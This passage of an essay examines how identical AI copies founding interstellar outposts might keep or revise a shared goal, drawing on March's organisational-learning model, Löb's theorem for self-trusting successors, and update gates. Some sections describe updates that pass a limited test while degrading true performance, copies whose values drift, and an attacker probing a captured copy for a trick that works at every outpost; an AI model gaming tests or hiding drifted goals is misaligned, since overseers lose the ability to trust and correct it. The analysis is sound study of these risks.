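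Hanson also suspected that making human minds more loyal would reduce something else, such as mental agility. Evolution and culture have long been adapting people to work in loyal teams, so easy improvements are unlikely to remain. This is a reasonable worry about emulations, but it gives little reason to expect the same tradeoff in AI systems not modelled on human brains.

Bostrom and Dai answer that copies can specialise while keeping the same values, so they don't need to merge. The reactor expert and the doctor can work side by side. An outpost can even transmit its reactor expert to another star as data, which no human employer can do. Fixing only the goal therefore need not mean giving up much skill, but every specialist needs checks as it learns, and a transmitted expert may arrive with values that have already drifted.

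### What a group loses by agreeing too soon

Specialists can still have too many opinions in common. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) simulated an organisation of 50 people and a world described by 30 statements, each either true or false. Each person starts with a random opinion on each statement, believing it true, believing it false or having no view. The organisation has an official view, which starts blank. In every round, people adopt the official view on some of the points where they differ from it, and the official view moves towards the majority opinion among people who are right more often than it is. Nobody can directly observe which statements are true.

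In March's model, everyone eventually agrees, rightly or wrongly. March found that groups ended up knowing more, on average over 80 runs, if their members adopted the official view slowly. Fast learners give up their correct opinions along with their mistakes, and once those opinions are gone, nothing remains to correct the official view. Groups did best when the official view changed quickly but their members learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group whose members all learned at the mixture's average speed.

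Identical copies would be an extreme case. If all 50 members began with the same random opinions, they would be right about 10 of the 30 facts, on average, and the official view could never do better than that. March's varied groups averaged more than 70% correct at every learning speed he plotted. Real copies would start with much better opinions than random ones, but in this model the group would still know no more than any single member.

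In March's model, new members helped when the world kept changing. Each fact had a 2% chance of reversing each round. With a fixed membership, accuracy rose and then fell to chance. Replacing about a tenth of the members each round prevented this, even though the newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. The newcomers helped because their opinions differed, and March noted that recruits closer to the official view would help much less. Resetting copies to one saved state brings in newcomers who are all alike, so it protects the goal without providing this benefit.

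The model probably exaggerates the danger for outposts, because they can observe the world. A copy with a mistaken theory of reactors will discover the mistake when the reactor stops. Mistakes that take centuries to show are more likely to survive as March describes.

Shared goals don't require shared beliefs, and they remove one obstacle to keeping beliefs varied. In March's model, slow learners contribute most of the new knowledge but fast learners get most of the benefit, so people have no obvious reason to learn slowly. Copies with the same goal wouldn't care which of them benefited, so some could work on unpromising theories for centuries without special reward. Distance also helps, because outposts 20 light-years apart can't adopt each other's opinions quickly.

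Copies that begin with different probabilities may choose incompatible plans, but they can avoid this by sharing their beliefs and dividing up the experiments. Suppose 100 outposts each design an engine, the quality of the designs follows a bell curve, and everyone eventually adopts the best. If the attempts are independent, the best engine will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The gain falls to about 0.8 standard deviations if the copies have such similar ideas that their attempts have a correlation of 0.9, and to zero if every outpost tries the same design.

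Current models show both the problem and a simple remedy. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), sixteen instances of an OpenAI model searched a grid of about 10,000 squares for the highest scores. Each could see the results of three others. Without further instructions, the instances tended to start at the centre. Adding one sentence that told them to choose their first square at random raised the group's average score by more than three times the estimated difference between the best and worst ways of linking the instances.

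That remedy took almost no effort, but it came from the researchers rather than the agents. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found that agents choosing whom to work with often settled on a single partner, and in one setting did worse than agents choosing at random. Founders would do well to build variety into the original plan, because the copies may not notice that they lack it.

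### Trusting a better successor

Fixing the mind also rules out replacing it with a better one. The founders might allow replacements if the old AI first proved that the new one was safe, but *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) identified a basic difficulty with this approach.

Suppose an AI acts only after proving that an action is safe, and wants to build a cleverer successor that works the same way. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general rule: if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. If both use the same proof system, the AI has to trust every proof its own system could produce. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that this is impossible with any consistent system of this kind.

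Let *P* be any claim, such as "opening the airlock is safe", and suppose the system contains the rule "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *P*". The proof then has four steps:

1. If *L* is provable, the system can also prove that it is provable. Together with *L*, this gives a proof of *P*.
2. By the rule, *P* is then true. So if *L* is provable, then *P*.
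3. That is exactly what *L* means, so the system has now proved *L*.
4. *L* is therefore provable, and *P* follows.

Since *P* could be anything, a system that trusted all its own proofs could prove every action safe, including deadly ones.

An AI can prove that a weaker system is reliable, but then each successor has to be weaker than the last. If the first AI could be followed by a hundred such successors and the outpost replaced its AI once a century, the outpost would run out of successors after 10,000 years. An AI that insisted on proof could not approve even an exact copy of itself to run a new colony.

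Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an endless line of agents to approve their successors without falling below a fixed strength. One is hardly practical because it requires the agents to believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considered letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its program it may rewrite, which is a form of rigidity. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and proposed two that avoid it.

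Few real decisions rest on proof, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to reasoning with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) built on this point, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They sketched proofs that, under certain assumptions, an agent using Dai's updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. In their most realistic version, each modification can change only one response to one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew them, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is. Even then, the result explains only why an agent might be content to stay as it is. An outpost couldn't use it to determine whether a cleverer successor has the same goal.

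Outposts could test successors instead. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate for proposed updates to an AI can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone could write an update that works out the gate's verdict, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Loyal copies would have no reason to write such an update, so the proof matters mainly when some copies have already drifted.

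Another of their results is more worrying for loyal copies. A gate that runs a limited test can guarantee improvement on that test, but Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates that each raise the test score but lower true performance. For example, an outpost that tests reactor controllers for one year might accept a long series of them, each producing slightly more power in the first year than the last but wearing the reactor out slightly sooner.

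An outpost must therefore risk either accepting some false improvements or rejecting some real ones. Rejecting some real improvements sacrifices much less output than rejecting all of them. If one real improvement appears every century and raises output by 5%, then after 5,000 years an outpost that accepts them all will have 11.5 times its original output, one that wrongly rejects a fifth of them will have 7.0 times, and one with a fixed mind will have gained nothing. Strict tests are therefore much better than a fixed design, as long as they also catch changes of goal.

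### Who loses when reflection stops?

A fixed interpretation can defeat the purpose of a goal. Suppose the goal is to preserve democracy, and the founders define democracy as one vote for each person. If people can later copy their minds, one candidate could make enough copies of herself to win every election without breaking the rule.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes how far an institution could go to avoid such difficulties. It could design simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep them from its other systems. It could stop any philosophical inquiry that might change its values, which could keep even an incoherent goal stable. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress and social change so that nobody faced a question the founders hadn't answered.

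Halting technology too early would hinder almost any goal. An institution that did so might be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, and it would have no outposts around other stars.

Halting moral inquiry is different, because keeping a goal fixed is not a loss by that goal's own standard. Suppose a copy's goal is to settle as many star systems as possible. If it came to doubt that settling them was worthwhile, it would settle fewer, so never questioning the goal serves its present goal better.

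The founders might see a fixed goal as a loss if they would have chosen a different one after more thought. People at the outposts might too, if the goal leaves out something they need. And if careful thought could discover moral truths, the copies may be making a mistake regardless of what anyone prefers. Inspectors could not correct that mistake, because every copy would be doing exactly what the founders asked.

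Permanence also has advantages by these other standards. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people might want to protect basic human rights forever, and that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over permanently. Random drift is unlikely to improve a good goal, so the founders lose little by preventing it. They lose more by preventing careful reflection, especially if they are unsure of their goal.

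### One flaw at every outpost

If the founders make a mistake, copying repeats it at every outpost. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If 1,000 outposts have independent designs, about ten will fail, and the chance that all of them fail is practically zero. If they share one design, there is a 1% chance that every outpost fails.

The average loss is ten outposts under either arrangement, so copies whose goal simply adds up the value of each outpost would have no preference between them. Founders who cared most that at least one outpost survived would strongly prefer separate designs. Unless the founders put that concern into the goal, perfectly loyal copies might make no special effort to avoid losing every outpost at once.

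A shared weakness is more dangerous if someone is looking for it. An attacker who captured one copy could try tricks on it in private until one worked, then use the same trick at every outpost. The attack could travel by radio as fast as any warning. *AGI and Lock-in* gives cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because some hacks might cause worldwide damage only where power is sufficiently centralised. It also lists alien civilisations as the most likely threat to an otherwise stable institution over billions of years. Such civilisations might be well placed to study a captured copy.

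The founders could reduce this risk by sending out several independently designed minds with the same goal. An attack that worked on one design might fail on the others. Drift might also spread less easily through shared data, since Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits passed only between closely related models. But the founders would have to check the goal of each design separately, and each mind could no longer predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Using different designs also wouldn't protect against a flaw in the shared goal.

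### A goal that allows for its own revision

Founders who doubt their goal can allow some changes to it without leaving it to drift. They could tell the copies to pursue whatever careful reflection supports, or fix a procedure for amending the goal, as many constitutions do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might do well to resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Changes from those sources would not be goal drift, because the original would endorse them.

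This would avoid most of the moral problems with rigidity if it worked, but the defences against drift can also block reflection. A stored original may reject a new moral conclusion because it missed the centuries of argument that led there. It might be better to ask the original only whether the copies followed the approved procedure. But that makes a bad procedure harder to correct, and letting the copies amend the procedure would create another way for their goals to drift.

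Separated outposts may also revise the goal differently. News from any one place reaches them at different times, so each would hear arguments in a different order, which may affect its conclusions. Suppose each outpost must answer ten hard questions as it reflects on the goal, with a 99% chance of giving the usual answer to each. Nearly a tenth of the outposts will then give a different answer to at least one question. Once outposts act on different goals, they have the conflicts that copying was supposed to prevent.

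None of this would matter if careful reflection led to the same conclusions from almost any starting point. *AGI and Lock-in* considers this possible, for instance if some form of moral realism is true. But then colonies that reflected carefully would come to agree even if they started with different goals, so they would have less need to be copies. If reflection doesn't converge so widely, the founders have to make sure that the copies, at least, reach the same conclusions.

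Much then depends on how the founders word the goal. "Do what I conclude after reflection" is agent-relative, so two outposts that reach different conclusions want different things. "Do what the original would have concluded after a thousand years of thought" refers to the same conclusion everywhere, so two outposts with different answers would disagree about a fact. Each could treat the other's answer as evidence, and neither would gain by hiding its arguments. They would have a team problem instead of a conflict, though they might still undo each other's work before the arguments arrived. The founders would also have to describe the thousand years of thought precisely enough to determine one answer, including the order in which the original considers arguments if that affects the result.

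Outposts in contact could amend the goal together. If no two were more than 1,000 light-years apart, they could all count the votes dated before the year 10,000 and adopt any successful amendment in the year 11,500. The extra 500 years would leave time to resend lost messages. Outposts that counted the same votes by the same rule would make the same change. But each amendment would take more than a thousand years, and if the result was very close, a missing vote could still lead some outposts to adopt an amendment that others rejected.

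Groups of galaxies that have lost contact can't vote together. The founders could tell each group to keep the last version of the goal they all shared, or let each group continue to revise it alone. If the groups revise it differently, at least they can't fight each other or undo each other's work.

The simplest way to make the same revisions everywhere is to make them before anyone leaves. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people could gradually make their society more stable while they decided, perhaps over hundreds of years, what to make permanent. For a colony that would last a million years, a thousand years of reflection beforehand would reduce its value by only about 0.1%. The loss could be much larger if the founders had a rival, because rival ships launched a thousand years earlier at 90% of the speed of light would already be 900 light-years away.
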